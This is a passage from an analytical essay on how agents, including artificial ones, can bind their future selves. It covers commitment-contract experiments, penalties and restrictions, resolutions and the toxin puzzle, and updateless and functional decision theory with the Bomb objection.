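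Classical game theory defines utility on outcomes, which record only the strategy each player chose. *Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) defines it on "situations", which are complete lists of the statements that are true in some chosen language. These statements can be about beliefs, so the model covers players who feel guilt or want to live up to others' expectations. In the paper's first example, Bob wants to propose to Alice, but only if she isn't expecting it.

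A hitchhiker that hates to disappoint people might have the following utilities in town.

| | Driver expects payment | Driver doesn't expect payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Keep the money | −1,500 | 0 |

This hitchhiker pays if the driver expects it to. Since the driver gives rides only to travellers he expects to pay, it can get out of the desert. But once it reaches town, it can easily keep the $1,000 by convincing the driver that it won't pay. A term based on the promise itself would prevent this, because the hitchhiker has made the promise whatever the driver now believes.

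In this model, players can prefer one state of the world to another only if their language can express the difference. An agent whose language has no statement for "I promised this driver $1,000" can't care about keeping that promise. The engineer also has to decide whether the agent's utility function should reward kept commitments or penalize broken ones. Rewarding each kept commitment gives the agent a reason to make thousands of trivial promises, while penalizing each broken one gives it a reason to avoid making promises at all.

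Whether such a term is a penalty or a change of goals depends on what the agent dislikes. Suppose someone in town offers to erase the hitchhiker's every memory of its promise. If the hitchhiker dislikes feeling guilty, it will accept and keep the money, just as it would accept a chance to get its deposit back. Guilt is then a penalty of size *d*, which forgetting removes. If the hitchhiker dislikes breaking promises, it will refuse, because it would still have broken this one. Its goals have changed, since it now prefers paying for its rescue to breaking its word and being rescued for free.

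The condition for keeping a commitment looks the same for an agent that only wants to avoid guilt and an agent that wants to keep its promises, and a large enough temptation will outweigh either motive. But only the first has a reason to look for ways to break a promise without feeling guilty. The second is therefore much safer to deal with as long as it still wants to keep its promises, though an agent that can rewrite itself might not keep that goal.

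### Experiments with commitment contracts

Economists have tested penalties on people who wanted to change their behavior. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, studied 2,000 smokers in the southern Philippines. A bank offered 781 of them an account where they could deposit money for six months but not withdraw it. At the end, they took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity.

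Only 83 people signed up. By the end, they had deposited about 550 pesos on average, or roughly a fifth of a month's income. Twenty-nine passed the test and 54 failed. The offer still seems to have helped. In a surprise test after twelve months, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. The control group's pass rate was between 9% and 15%, depending on how the researchers counted people who did not take the test.

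The smokers' later selves could keep this penalty small, since the account required an opening deposit of only 50 pesos (about $1) and they could stop adding to it. Clients who failed the test had an average of 277 pesos at stake, compared with 1,080 for those who passed. This doesn't prove that larger deposits helped people quit, because those who were already succeeding may have been more willing to save.

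Smokers could also pass the six-month test without quitting, because the bank scheduled it up to four weeks in advance and abstaining for as little as a few days could be enough. The penalty ended with the contract, and of the 29 who passed at six months, 15 failed at twelve. One client who worked in a bar said that the fear of losing her savings had helped her resist the cigarettes people offered her, but she started smoking again after the program ended.

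We can't attribute the whole effect to the money, because nearly all the clients also had access to a deposit collector who visited every week. Giné and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the deposit from that of the visits, which may have reminded clients of their goal or made them embarrassed to smell of smoke.

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, compared a penalty with a restriction in one experiment, also in the southern Philippines. She randomly assigned 913 people to three groups. Half could open an account that committed them to regular deposits. Those who fell three deposits behind lost a sum they had chosen, which went to charity. A quarter could open an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a chosen date or amount. The rest were a control group.

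| | Penalty for missed deposits | Block on withdrawals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the offer | 27% | 42% |
| What happened to those who accepted | 55% defaulted | 79% made no deposit after the first |
| Average extra savings compared with the control group, including people who declined | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |

The penalty raised average savings almost three times as much as the restriction, even though most people who accepted it defaulted. Those who defaulted lost 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

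About 80% of the penalty clients chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed. Of the 63 who defaulted, 35 stopped right after their opening deposit. If bad luck had caused the defaults, they should have been spread over the following months. There should also have been fewer, since only about 2.8% of people reported an emergency in any given week. John suggests that many clients underestimated how large a penalty they needed.

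Her model shows how this can happen. Suppose a woman earns 100 in each of two months and wants to buy something that costs 160 and is worth 200 to her. To afford it, she must save 60 in the first month. Each month, she has a 10% chance of losing her income.

1. If she saves the 60, she can expect to be better off next month by 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × (200 − 100) = 96.
2. When the time comes to save, she will count next month's benefits at only half their value, or 48. This is less than 60, so she will save only if failing to save costs her at least 12.
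3. Beforehand, she thinks she will count them at 0.6 of their value, or 57.6. A penalty of 2.4 therefore looks large enough to her.
4. She signs up with a penalty of 2.4, doesn't save, and loses the 2.4.

If she had believed that she would count next month's benefits at 0.7 of their value, she would have expected to save without help, so she would not have signed up and would have lost nothing. If she had known the true figure, she would have chosen a penalty of 12 and saved. In this model, a penalty harms only people who know they have a problem but underestimate it, even slightly.

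John's data fit this pattern. Among people whose answers showed a bias towards immediate rewards, those who reported stronger temptation were less likely to accept the penalty account. Those who did accept it tended to choose larger penalties. But a large penalty wasn't guaranteed to work, because the bank could take only what was in the account. A client who promised 1,000 pesos but deposited 250 could lose only 250.

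Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) had earlier tested the same kind of restriction in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*. They offered it to 710 bank clients, of whom 202 accepted, and after a year it had raised average savings by 81 percentage points compared with the control group. But nothing in the account forced clients to deposit more. John reports that half of its users never made a second deposit, and that only six of the 62 who set a target amount reached it within a year. Ashraf and colleagues point out that a client who didn't want to save more could also have got around the target by borrowing the missing money for five minutes, though they found no evidence that anyone did.

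Penalties have worked much better when they were large and the task was manageable. John's review of other studies describes some data-entry workers who chose a contract that halved their day's earnings if they missed a target they had set themselves. They set cautious targets and met them 97.4% of the time. By contrast, only 20% of people who bet money on losing weight won their bets.

A commitment can also change what people do without any formal penalty. In *Soft Commitments, Reminders and Academic Performance*, Himmler, Jäckle and Weinschenk (2017) let university students sign a non-binding agreement to stay on track for graduation. These students made better progress, while a reminder alone had no effect. They may have wanted to avoid embarrassment or keep their word, or they may simply have stuck to a decision once they had made it.

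### Penalties for an artificial agent

The success rates in these experiments are a poor guide to how often an artificial agent would keep a commitment. Many of the participants had an addiction or a bias towards immediate rewards, and engineers need not build either into a machine. Some smokers may have stayed off cigarettes after the contract ended because they had lost the habit. An agent whose code and weights stay fixed wouldn't lose a habit this way, so it might return to its old behavior as soon as the penalty ended.

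An artificial agent may also have nothing to lose. A fine matters only to an agent that wants money or something money can buy. If an agent runs for an hour and then shuts down for good, a penalty next week won't affect its choice unless it cares about what happens after it shuts down.

An artificial agent, though, may find it easier to avoid the mistake that John's clients seem to have made. Before committing, it could run copies of itself through the later choice with different penalties to see which penalties are large enough. As with the programs that simulate each other, this fails if a copy can tell the test from reality.

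The cost of disabling the enforcement is harder to estimate. A smoker doesn't get better at cheating a urine test in the six months after he signs up, but an agent may receive an upgrade in that time. Its earlier self may think that forging the driver's confirmation would cost $5,000, and its later self may find a way to do it for $5. The earlier self therefore needs to estimate *d* for the most capable version of itself that might face the choice.

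### Penalties and restrictions compared

The two methods differ most when circumstances change. Suppose the hitchhiker arrives in town and finds it urgently needs $1,000 for a repair worth $5,000 to it. If it has left a $1,500 deposit, it can keep the $1,000, pay for the repair and give up the deposit. If it has put $1,000 in escrow for the driver, it can't use that money. A restriction can include exceptions, but the earlier self has to think of them. For example, both of John's accounts released clients without penalty in a medical emergency, though nobody used this provision in the first six months.

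Someone else may therefore be able to defeat a penalty by offering the later self more than it would lose by deviating. Suppose a hitchhiker has no repair to pay for and is certain to lose its $1,500 deposit if it keeps the driver's $1,000. Breaking its promise would leave it $500 worse off, so anyone who offers it more than $500 can get it to break the promise. A bribe has no effect on a later self that can't deviate, though the money could fund an attempt to break the barrier.

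To check whether a restriction binds an agent, an outsider examines the barrier and asks what the agent could do to get past it. To check a penalty, the outsider also has to know what the agent wants, because a fine that would ruin one agent may not deter another.

| | Restriction-based precommitment | Regret-based precommitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the later self can still do | Only what the barrier leaves open | Anything, at a price |
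| What new information can release it | News that meets an exception built into the barrier, or that reveals a way past it | News that makes deviating worth more than the expected penalty, or that makes enforcement look less likely |
| What an outsider must check | Whether the barrier blocks every route to deviating, and who can remove it | What the agent would gain by deviating, how much it minds the penalty, how likely enforcement is, and what disabling it would cost |
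| How it fails | The later self breaks the barrier, finds another route, or does nothing when the commitment was to act | The penalty is too small, the later self underestimates it, someone offers a large enough bribe, or the later self disables the enforcement |

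## Holding to a decision without being bound

Barriers and deposits depend on something outside the later self's control, and a hitchhiker stranded in the desert may have nothing like that. It can still resolve to pay, just by deciding to. People get a great deal done this way. Ferrero (2006), in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, recalls the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that nobody would ever get their feet wet if we could predict the weather as well as we predict people from their stated intentions. But when the time comes, people usually still have a reason to do what they intended, while the hitchhiker will have no reason to pay.

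### Whether an agent can release itself

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound," because whoever can bind can also release. If Ann promises Bob a loan, she needs his permission to back out, but she can release herself from a promise to save the money whenever she wants to spend it.

The philosopher Richard Moran makes the same point about decisions. As Ferrero explains it, undoing a decision takes no more than making it did, so anyone who sees that he can bind himself must also see that he can unbind himself. Sartre described a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. When he next has the chance to play, he finds his resolution is only a memory and nothing prevents him from gambling. Ferrero stresses that the gambler is not weak-willed, since the same would be true of any past resolution.

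This objection proves that a resolution leaves the option open and so can't be a true precommitment, but it proves much less about whether a resolution is reliable. Bob is free to release Ann, but he probably won't, because he wants the loan. Likewise, a later self that can drop a resolution will do so only if it sees some reason to, such as the $1,000 the hitchhiker would save by not paying.

Kant noticed that a duty to oneself is contradictory if the self that imposes it and the self that owes it are the same in the same sense. Software can separate the two. In the program that looks up stored decisions, one part stores the decision and another carries it out, and the second part may be unable to erase anything. But the decision then holds because of a barrier inside the program, so it is more than a resolution.

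Ferrero's own example is a lecturer who decides to spill ink during tomorrow's lecture to illustrate a point about intentional action. She could take a pill that will make her arm jerk into the inkpot, or hire someone to kill her if she doesn't spill the ink. Or she could just decide, and spill it tomorrow because she decided to. Ferrero argues that such a decision works without force or manipulation because the reasons for spilling the ink will still be there tomorrow. She won't have to think it through again because she will remember having done so. This is a good account of ordinary resolutions, and it explains why the hitchhiker's resolution to pay is so fragile, because the reason for paying was to get out of the desert, and that reason is gone once the hitchhiker is in town.

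### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) presents a case in which you have no outside reason to keep a resolution. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (Hinchman 2010) describes the case as follows. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a certain toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you quite ill for a day or two but do no lasting harm. A reliable device will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will reach your account in the morning, and you can keep it without drinking the toxin.

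Most people would happily be ill for two days for a million dollars. Yet it seems that they can't win it.

1. By noon, the money is either in your account or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that.
2. At noon, you will therefore have a reason not to drink and no reason to drink.
3. You know this at midnight, so you expect that you will not drink if you are thinking clearly.
4. You can't sincerely intend to do something that you expect to have every reason not to do.
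5. So you can't form the intention, and you don't get the money.

The billionaire's rules exclude a machine that administers the toxin, which would be a restriction, and a side bet that you will drink it, which would be a penalty. They also exclude forgetting the facts or making yourself irrational, which leaves only a resolution.

The driver gives the hitchhiker a ride if he predicts that the hitchhiker will pay later, whereas the billionaire rewards a present intention to act. A hitchhiker who would pay out of habit could therefore get a ride without intending to pay. The two problems are otherwise alike. In both, the agent gets its reward before it acts, and by then acting has only downsides.

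### Plans that were worth adopting

Kavka meant his puzzle as a challenge to David Gauthier, who held that rational agents sometimes keep agreements even when they would gain more by breaking them. Gauthier answered in several papers, including *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he proposed judging an act by the plan it belongs to. An agent should complete a plan if it can expect to do better by completing it than it would have done without adopting it.

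If the illness is as bad as losing $1,000, someone who intends to drink and then drinks is $999,000 better off than someone who never formed the plan, so drinking passes Gauthier's test. Paying also passes for the hitchhiker, who is far better off in town without the $1,000 than still in the desert.

The difficulty is that at noon you could keep the full million without drinking the toxin. Gauthier can reply that someone who would skip the toxin could never have formed the intention to drink it, so getting the million without drinking was never possible. That was a good reason at midnight to be the kind of person who drinks. But at noon the million is already in the bank, and it is hard to see why the later self should compare its options with a past that didn't happen. Kavka concludes that you can't form the intention, which Hinchman calls the received view.

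Gauthier's test also gives different results for promises and threats. Suppose a defender threatens to retaliate, the attacker attacks anyway, and retaliating would lower the defender's payoff by 50. Carrying out the threat would now leave the defender worse off than if it had never made one, so under the test the defender no longer has to retaliate. An agent known to follow this test could get a ride out of the desert but couldn't deter an attacker by threatening retaliation that would lower its own payoff.

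Edward McClennen defended a related view, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent adopts the best plan and then follows it, even when it would choose differently if it considered only what lies ahead. In sophisticated choice, the agent instead predicts what its later selves will do and picks the best plan they will follow. Strotz proposed this strategy for his consumer as an alternative to precommitment.

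*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) shows that sophisticated choice can waste money. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent dislikes bets with unknown odds. Before someone tosses a fair coin and then draws a ball, the agent can choose one of two games.

- In the simple game, it gets $1 for certain. It also wins $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow.
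- In the flexible game, it chooses a colour after seeing the coin. It can bet $100 on red. Or it can bet on black after heads and on yellow after tails, which earns it $2 for certain as well.

The best plan is to play the flexible game and take the $2 bets. Before the toss, this plan has a 1/3 chance of winning $100 whatever the mix of black and yellow, because the coin is equally likely to pick either colour. It always pays $1 more than the simple game. But if the coin lands heads, for example, the agent then faces a bet on black with unknown odds, so it will switch to red. A sophisticated agent foresees this and plays the simple game, which leaves it $1 worse off in every possible case because it can't trust itself to follow the plan. A resolute agent takes the $2 bet as planned and gets the extra dollar.

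Jaffray argues that the later selves should cooperate because they share some interests with the earlier self and because successive selves can't hide their intentions from one another. This may be enough in the urn case, since the later self might be ashamed to throw away a dollar. It isn't enough for the hitchhiker, whose earlier self has already done its part and can't respond if the later self keeps the money.

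For software, Jaffray's question is partly one of design. In the mildest scheme he considers, a program deletes from its decision tree every act that isn't part of an undominated plan, meaning a plan that no other plan beats or equals in every case. It then chooses freely among the rest. This program never pays to end up back where it started or to avoid free information, but Jaffray shows that it can still end up with a dominated plan. To rule that out, its later selves have to follow more of the earlier self's instructions. In a passage that Ferrero quotes, McClennen himself accepted that a resolute agent seems able to undo its resolution with another act of will.

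### Which resolutions an agent can expect to keep

Michael Bratman, a philosopher who studies planning, agrees with Kavka about the toxin but thinks that other resolutions can be rational. According to Hinchman, Bratman's "no-regret condition" requires an agent that forms an intention to expect two things:

- If it follows through, it won't regret doing so.
- If it doesn't follow through, it will regret that.

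Regret here is the ordinary feeling of wishing you had acted differently. Someone who resolves to have only one glass of wine meets the condition, because by morning she will be glad if she stopped and sorry if she didn't. Someone who resolves to drink the toxin fails both parts. The hitchhiker fails them too, since it will look back on paying as a waste of $1,000. So Bratman's condition supports resolutions against a passing temptation, such as the Sirens' song, but not the resolution to pay that the driver wants.

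Hinchman argues that Bratman's condition is too weak. In his version of Kavka's story, you also have to give an important lecture tomorrow afternoon, and a serious objection to your argument has just occurred to you. Spending the morning reconsidering whether to drink the toxin would be worse for you than the illness. You now expect to regret reconsidering, and you expect not to regret drinking, so you meet Bratman's condition. Hinchman still thinks you can't form the intention to drink, because you benefit from leaving the question alone and still see no point in drinking the toxin. He concludes that to form an intention, you must expect not to regret having *trusted* the self that formed it. You can't expect that here, because that self gave you no reason to drink.

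Hinchman had earlier taken the opposite view of this case, and the question is hard to settle. But the driver gets his money whether or not the hitchhiker's state of mind qualifies as an intention, as long as the hitchhiker acts on its stored decision because reconsidering would cost it more than the $1,000 at stake. Expensive deliberation can make a resolution reliable in practice, though it works like a penalty and stops being effective if the later self gets a faster processor.

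Verbeek builds on Bratman's theory, holding that a person can have reasons for deciding early that will no longer apply when she acts, such as the danger of a last-minute mistake. In his example, Ulysses walks home past a bar called the Sirens and decides in advance not to go in, because he doubts he will judge the bar's attractions correctly once his friends are calling. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an eleven-year-old who thinks girls are "yucky" but has noticed that older boys stop thinking so. Mark has no reason to resolve to avoid girls for life, because his later judgment will probably be right for a sixteen-year-old. The hitchhiker is more like Mark than Ulysses, since it has no reason to think it will misjudge anything in town.

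### Deciding early

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, claims that even a causal decision theorist should drink the toxin and take one box in Newcomb's problem. He had favored taking both boxes for decades. His new argument depends on when the decision happens.

Decision theorists often draw a problem as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The usual graph of the toxin puzzle includes drinking the toxin, the illness, the detector's reading and the prize. No arrow runs from drinking to the reading, so drinking looks pointless. Spohn adds the decision to the graph and calls the result a reflexive model.

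1. If you decide at noon, your decision affects only whether you drink. You should decide not to.
2. If you decide before midnight, your decision affects both the reading and whether you drink.
3. An early decision to drink therefore causes you to win the prize and be ill. An early decision not to drink causes neither.
4. The prize is worth more than the illness costs, so you should decide early to drink. At noon, you carry this out without further thought.

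The early decision causes both the reading and the drinking, so the drinking does not have to affect the reading backwards in time. In Newcomb's problem, a disposition to take one box likewise causes both the prediction and the choice.

Spohn concedes that this is less natural in Newcomb's problem, where people usually start thinking when they see the boxes. He suggests that they may have been committed all along without thinking about it, much as most people have long believed there are no polar bears in Africa without ever asking themselves. He calls this the only weak part of his account.

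The step from an early decision to the later act seems at least as weak. In Spohn's sense, being decided includes refusing to reconsider and not thinking that you might. If you expect to make a second decision about the same act, you don't think you've made the first yet. A commenter on *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* complained that Spohn merely assumes precommitment. The commenter has a point, because Sartre's gambler can't find the link that Spohn needs between the decision at midnight and the act at noon.

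Spohn allows that an observer may see someone decide twice. His example is a woman who sincerely promises to marry a man and, two weeks later, just as firmly no longer wants to. His model describes only the agent's view, but the driver is an observer, and he needs to know how often travellers who sincerely decide in the desert decide again in town.

### Agents that cannot bind themselves

If resolutions are unreliable, some agents will have no way to bind themselves. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne examined what can happen to such agents in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004). In their case of Satan's apple, as Meacham retells it, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half as big as the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that he has offered every piece within two minutes. The first piece is half the apple and is worth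 1/2 to her, the second is a quarter and is worth 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her.

Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, taking one more can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. So she gains by taking each piece, and she takes them all. The whole apple is worth 1, and she ends with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself at the start to take only the first 100 pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden. (There is no best number to choose, since 101 pieces are better than 100, so she has to settle for a number that is good enough.)

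A resolution to stop at 100 is easy to break here. Each time Satan offers another piece after that, Eve can make an exception at no risk, but she is ruined if she makes one every time.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that the ability to bind oneself is very useful but that lacking it is not a failure of rationality. Meacham generalizes this into the Binding Principle, under which bad results don't count against a decision theory if they arise only for agents that can't bind themselves.

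The principle has some surprising effects. Evidential decision theorists point out that they get rich in Newcomb's problem. Arntzenius replied with a case in which they lose money. You bet on ten baseball games between the Yankees, who win 90% of the time, and the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. Whichever you are told, you would rather learn that you had bet on the Red Sox, because you would win $2 instead of $1 or lose $1 instead of $2. Evidential decision theorists therefore bet on the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 in total, while causal decision theorists bet on the Yankees and can expect to win $7.

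Under the Binding Principle, this case no longer counts against evidential decision theory, because an evidential decision theorist could have bound herself beforehand to back the Yankees. But the causal theorist's losses in Newcomb's problem still count when the predictor acts before she is born, because she had no chance to bind herself first. So a principle meant to protect standard decision theory favours the evidential version over the causal one.

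Meacham rejects the principle because an agent that can bind itself faces a different problem, with more options. Telling Eve that she would have been fine in another situation doesn't help her. Knowing everything would help her too, but nobody excuses a theory's bad advice just because it harms only people who don't know everything. Meacham accepts that a theory is not at fault if no theory could do better without binding, but he describes one that he thinks can.

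His "committal decision theory" ranks policies instead of acts, and it uses the agent's *initial* credences and utilities:

CoEU(*s*) = Σ ic(*w* : *s*) × iu(*w*)

This is the usual formula for expected utility, with a policy *s* in place of an act and initial credences and values (ic and iu) in place of current ones. The agent then does whatever the best policy assigns to its present situation, which is in effect what it would have bound itself to do. According to Meacham, this takes no willpower or foresight, and the agent need never have committed itself to anything. The rule therefore applies even when the predictor acted before the agent was born.

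### Choosing as if before the evidence

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed much the same idea on LessWrong in 2009 under the name updateless decision theory. The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posted there the same year. Omega, an extremely reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. He explains all this, tells you truthfully that the coin landed tails, and asks for the $100.

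An updateless agent reasons as follows.

1. It lists its policies. It can pay if Omega asks, or refuse if he asks.
2. It goes back to the credences it had before the toss, which were 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails.
3. It uses them to work out the average result of each policy.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

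4. It picks the policy with the higher average, which is to pay if asked.
5. It looks at what has actually happened. Omega has asked, so it pays.

A causal or evidential decision theorist instead starts from what it now knows. That leaves only the tails column, where paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so it refuses.

The updateless agent keeps its earlier credences and its goals fixed. It can accept that the coin landed tails. It uses that observation in step 5 to find out which part of its policy applies, but not in step 3 to decide which policy is best. The calculation doesn't give any claim a probability of 1. The agent can doubt what it saw, and, as in Spohn's account of deliberation, it never needs a credence that it will pay. The argument from certainty therefore doesn't apply to it.

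The predictor needn't be perfect either. If Omega is right with probability *p*, a payer averages $5,000 × *p* − $50 and a refuser averages $5,000 × (1 − *p*), so paying is the better policy whenever *p* is above 0.505. If the agent would pay only nine times in ten, and Omega pays on heads at the same rate, the average is 0.9 × $4,950 = $4,455, so a small chance of deviation costs the agent little.

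Following through on a plan is harder to justify in counterfactual mugging than in the toxin puzzle or the desert hitchhiker case. The hitchhiker that pays has at least survived because it was disposed to pay. An agent that pays Omega $100 on tails gets nothing in return, because it could have received the $10,000 only on heads. Gauthier's test would let the agent abandon the plan, since completing it now leaves the agent worse off than if it had never had one.

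How far back the agent goes for its earlier credences can change what it should do. Meacham mentions several possibilities, including the agent's first credences and those it ought to have with no evidence at all. Suppose you learned last week that the coin lands heads only once in 1,000 tosses. By last week's credences, paying is worth 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90, so you should refuse. By the credences you had before that, it is worth $4,950, so you should pay. Others therefore can't tell what an agent will do just from hearing that it is updateless. They also need to know which credences it uses.

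### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares go further with functional decision theory. An agent using this theory treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function that other systems may also compute, and asks which output would have the best results. For example, suppose you play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself in another room. If you both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if you both defect, each gets $1,000. Your choice can't causally affect the copy's, but the two must match because they are outputs of the same function. A functional decision theorist therefore compares only these two results and cooperates.

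MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate the two ideas in this theory. They write a causal decision theorist's value for an act as

E[*U* | do(act), observations]

This is the utility the agent expects if something sets its act from outside, given everything it has observed. They write the functional decision theorist's value as

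E[*U* | do(decision rule)]

The agent here sets its whole rule for choosing, and the formula no longer includes its observations. Removing the observations makes the agent updateless. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this alone explains why the agent leaves the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, so an updateless causal decision theorist would leave it too. The agent needs the idea of a shared function only for cases like the copy, where changing its rule changes the copy's rule logically rather than physically.

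An agent's willingness to be bound is a useful test of when such reasoning applies. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Newcomb's problem with an imaginary case where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. A causal decision theorist would bind itself in advance to take one box, but it would turn down a device that bound it never to smoke, because not smoking wouldn't remove the lesion. Functional decision theorists take one box and smoke. Spohn makes nearly the same distinction. He would smoke if a gene caused both the desire to smoke and the cancer, but not if the desire itself caused the cancer.

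Yudkowsky and Soares say that their agents don't need binding precommitments, since they can adopt the best disposition on the spot. Once in town, a functional decision theorist asks which output of its decision function would be best, including that output's effect on the driver's prediction, and pays. If it thinks again, it asks the same question and gets the same answer.

This answers Hobbes better than any of the theories of resolutions can. The later self can still release itself but doesn't want to. Sartre's gambler relied on yesterday's decision having force today, whereas this agent works out its policy afresh and arrives at the same act.

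### Bomb

The most famous objection to functional decision theory is the philosopher William MacAskill's Bomb case. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (Schmied, 2026) gives a tidied version. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the Right box will cover your living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The Left box contains a live bomb, and if you take it, you will burn slowly to death.

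Omega, who died long ago, put the bomb in Left because he predicted that you would take Right on seeing it there. If he had predicted that you would take Left, he would have left that box empty. He is wrong only once in a trillion trillion (10^24) cases.

Almost everyone would take Right. But if the cleaning is as bad as losing $100, someone who commits to Right in advance almost certainly takes that loss, while someone who commits to Left almost certainly finds an empty box and loses nothing, with a one in 10^24 chance of burning to death. Left is the better policy unless that death is worse than losing $100 × 10^24, or $10^26. A functional decision theorist therefore takes Left even when they can see the bomb.

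Schmied reports that MacAskill considers this a decisive objection and that Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a paper on the theory, calls the recommendation "insane". Defenders reply that people who would take Left practically never see a bomb, so it is misleading to judge the policy by the one case where it goes wrong. That is true, but one commenter on Schmied's essay points out that the question is what to do if you do find yourself in that case. Another suggests that you should assume you are Omega's simulation and take Left to spare the real you the cleaning. But Schmied's version doesn't specify that Omega simulated anyone, so you have no particular reason to think you are a simulation.

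Much of Bomb's force comes from the predictor's error rate of one in 10^24, which nobody could have good evidence for. If, before the prediction, you thought there was a 0.001 chance that Omega was a fraud who placed bombs by tossing a coin, then a policy of taking Left even when you see a bomb would give you a 0.0005 chance of death. A policy of taking Right when you see a bomb costs about $100. Right is therefore better if you would pay more than about $200,000 to avoid burning to death, as nearly everyone would. So an updateless agent with ordinary doubts about the predictor also takes Right. But this doesn't answer MacAskill, who stipulates that you have no such doubts. If you accept the stipulation, you have to choose between a policy that is better in advance and an act that is obviously better now.

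The live bomb is also evidence about whether you were committed to Left. Suppose you were 99.9999% sure that you were. The chance of seeing a bomb was one in 10^24 if you were committed and nearly 1 if you weren't, so after seeing it, the odds are about 10^18 to 1 that you were never committed. An agent with a credence of exactly 1 in its own commitment would have to ignore this evidence and conclude that Omega had made an error. An agent with even slight doubt should conclude that it is almost certainly about to take Right. As with other forecasts of one's own choice, this isn't a reason to take Right, but it shows that a sincere belief in one's commitment is weak evidence when a good predictor disagrees.

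### One general commitment

Schmied thinks the two sides are answering different questions, and he proposes that we stop calling functional decision theory a decision theory. In his blackmail example, Omega can threaten to reveal something embarrassing about you unless you pay him $100. Making the threat leaves Omega slightly worse off, and he makes it only if he predicts you will pay. Everyone agrees you should precommit to not paying, if you can. Schmied suggests that you make one "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" would study how we should make our later selves act irrationally.

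According to Schmied, people who make this commitment will act like functional decision theorists, without having to claim that they can affect the past or that burning to death is rational. He doesn't fully accept this picture. He thinks anyone who tries to justify taking the Left box will end up facing metaphysical questions about whether the world they see is real.

Wei Dai objected in the comments that this concedes too much. He considers the meaning of "rational" more important than making the recommendations easier to accept. He thinks we shouldn't concede that we must force our future selves to be irrational until we have ruled out a more elegant theory on which we always do what is rational. He also worried that winning people over with a compromise would leave everyone more confused later. Schmied answered that starting a conversation with smaller claims can help, and that one could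 also say rationality has two sides, one for decisions and one for commitments.

This difference affects whether the commitment will hold. If the later self thinks that paying the driver is rational, it has no reason to release itself. If it thinks that paying is irrational and that it is merely being loyal to its past self, it will find a reason to break the commitment every time it reasons well about its situation. Schmied's version is therefore harder to keep in town, although it is easier to accept in the desert.

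For a person, the great commitment seems to be the same thing as a resolution. Schmied describes it as a psychological change, a new sense of "acting correctly". In his telling of Bomb, the agent lunges for the Right box and something stops its hand inches away. Schmied assumes in this story that the change has taken hold, without explaining what would make it do so. Hobbes's objection applies to one large resolution as much as to many small ones, and perhaps more, since an agent that breaks a general commitment once has reason to doubt it in every case.

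The great commitment is also very vague. Schmied says that we can work out later what it would have been good to precommit to, and one reader asked whether he had just committed himself to demanding $9 in every game about splitting $10. The later self has to answer such questions while it is tempted to back out. In Schmied's story, the agent facing the bomb suddenly sees merit in the view that no amount of cleaning could be as bad as burning to death. It admits a moment later that it doesn't believe this, but a less honest agent would have used the argument to escape the commitment.

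A program can be committed in more than name. Suppose an engineer builds the hitchhiker so that an updateless procedure makes all its choices. Unlike the program that looks up stored decisions, this one can work out the best policy for a case it has never considered. But it pays only if the same procedure is still running in town and still selects paying as the best policy. If the procedure has a 0.95 probability of still running and, given that, a 0.9 probability of selecting payment, and the agent otherwise keeps the money, then the agent pays with a probability of about 0.86. That would satisfy the driver, but not someone relying on the agent to protect a secret key.

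An agent can also have the right decision theory but overestimate how reliably it will follow it. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to drink if she goes. Under committal decision theory, she should go, because the theory ranks policies as if she will carry them out, and the best policy is to go and not drink. Suppose an evening there without drinking is worth 10 to her, a night of drinking is worth −50, and staying at home is worth 0. If she has a 0.7 chance of drinking, going is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 50 = −32. She should stay at home, or leave her money with a friend. An updateless agent with a fault in its code has the same problem. Before it relies on its policy, it has to estimate how likely it is to carry the policy out, and if that probability is too low, it still needs a barrier or a deposit.

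## Keeping a commitment when the agent can rewrite itself

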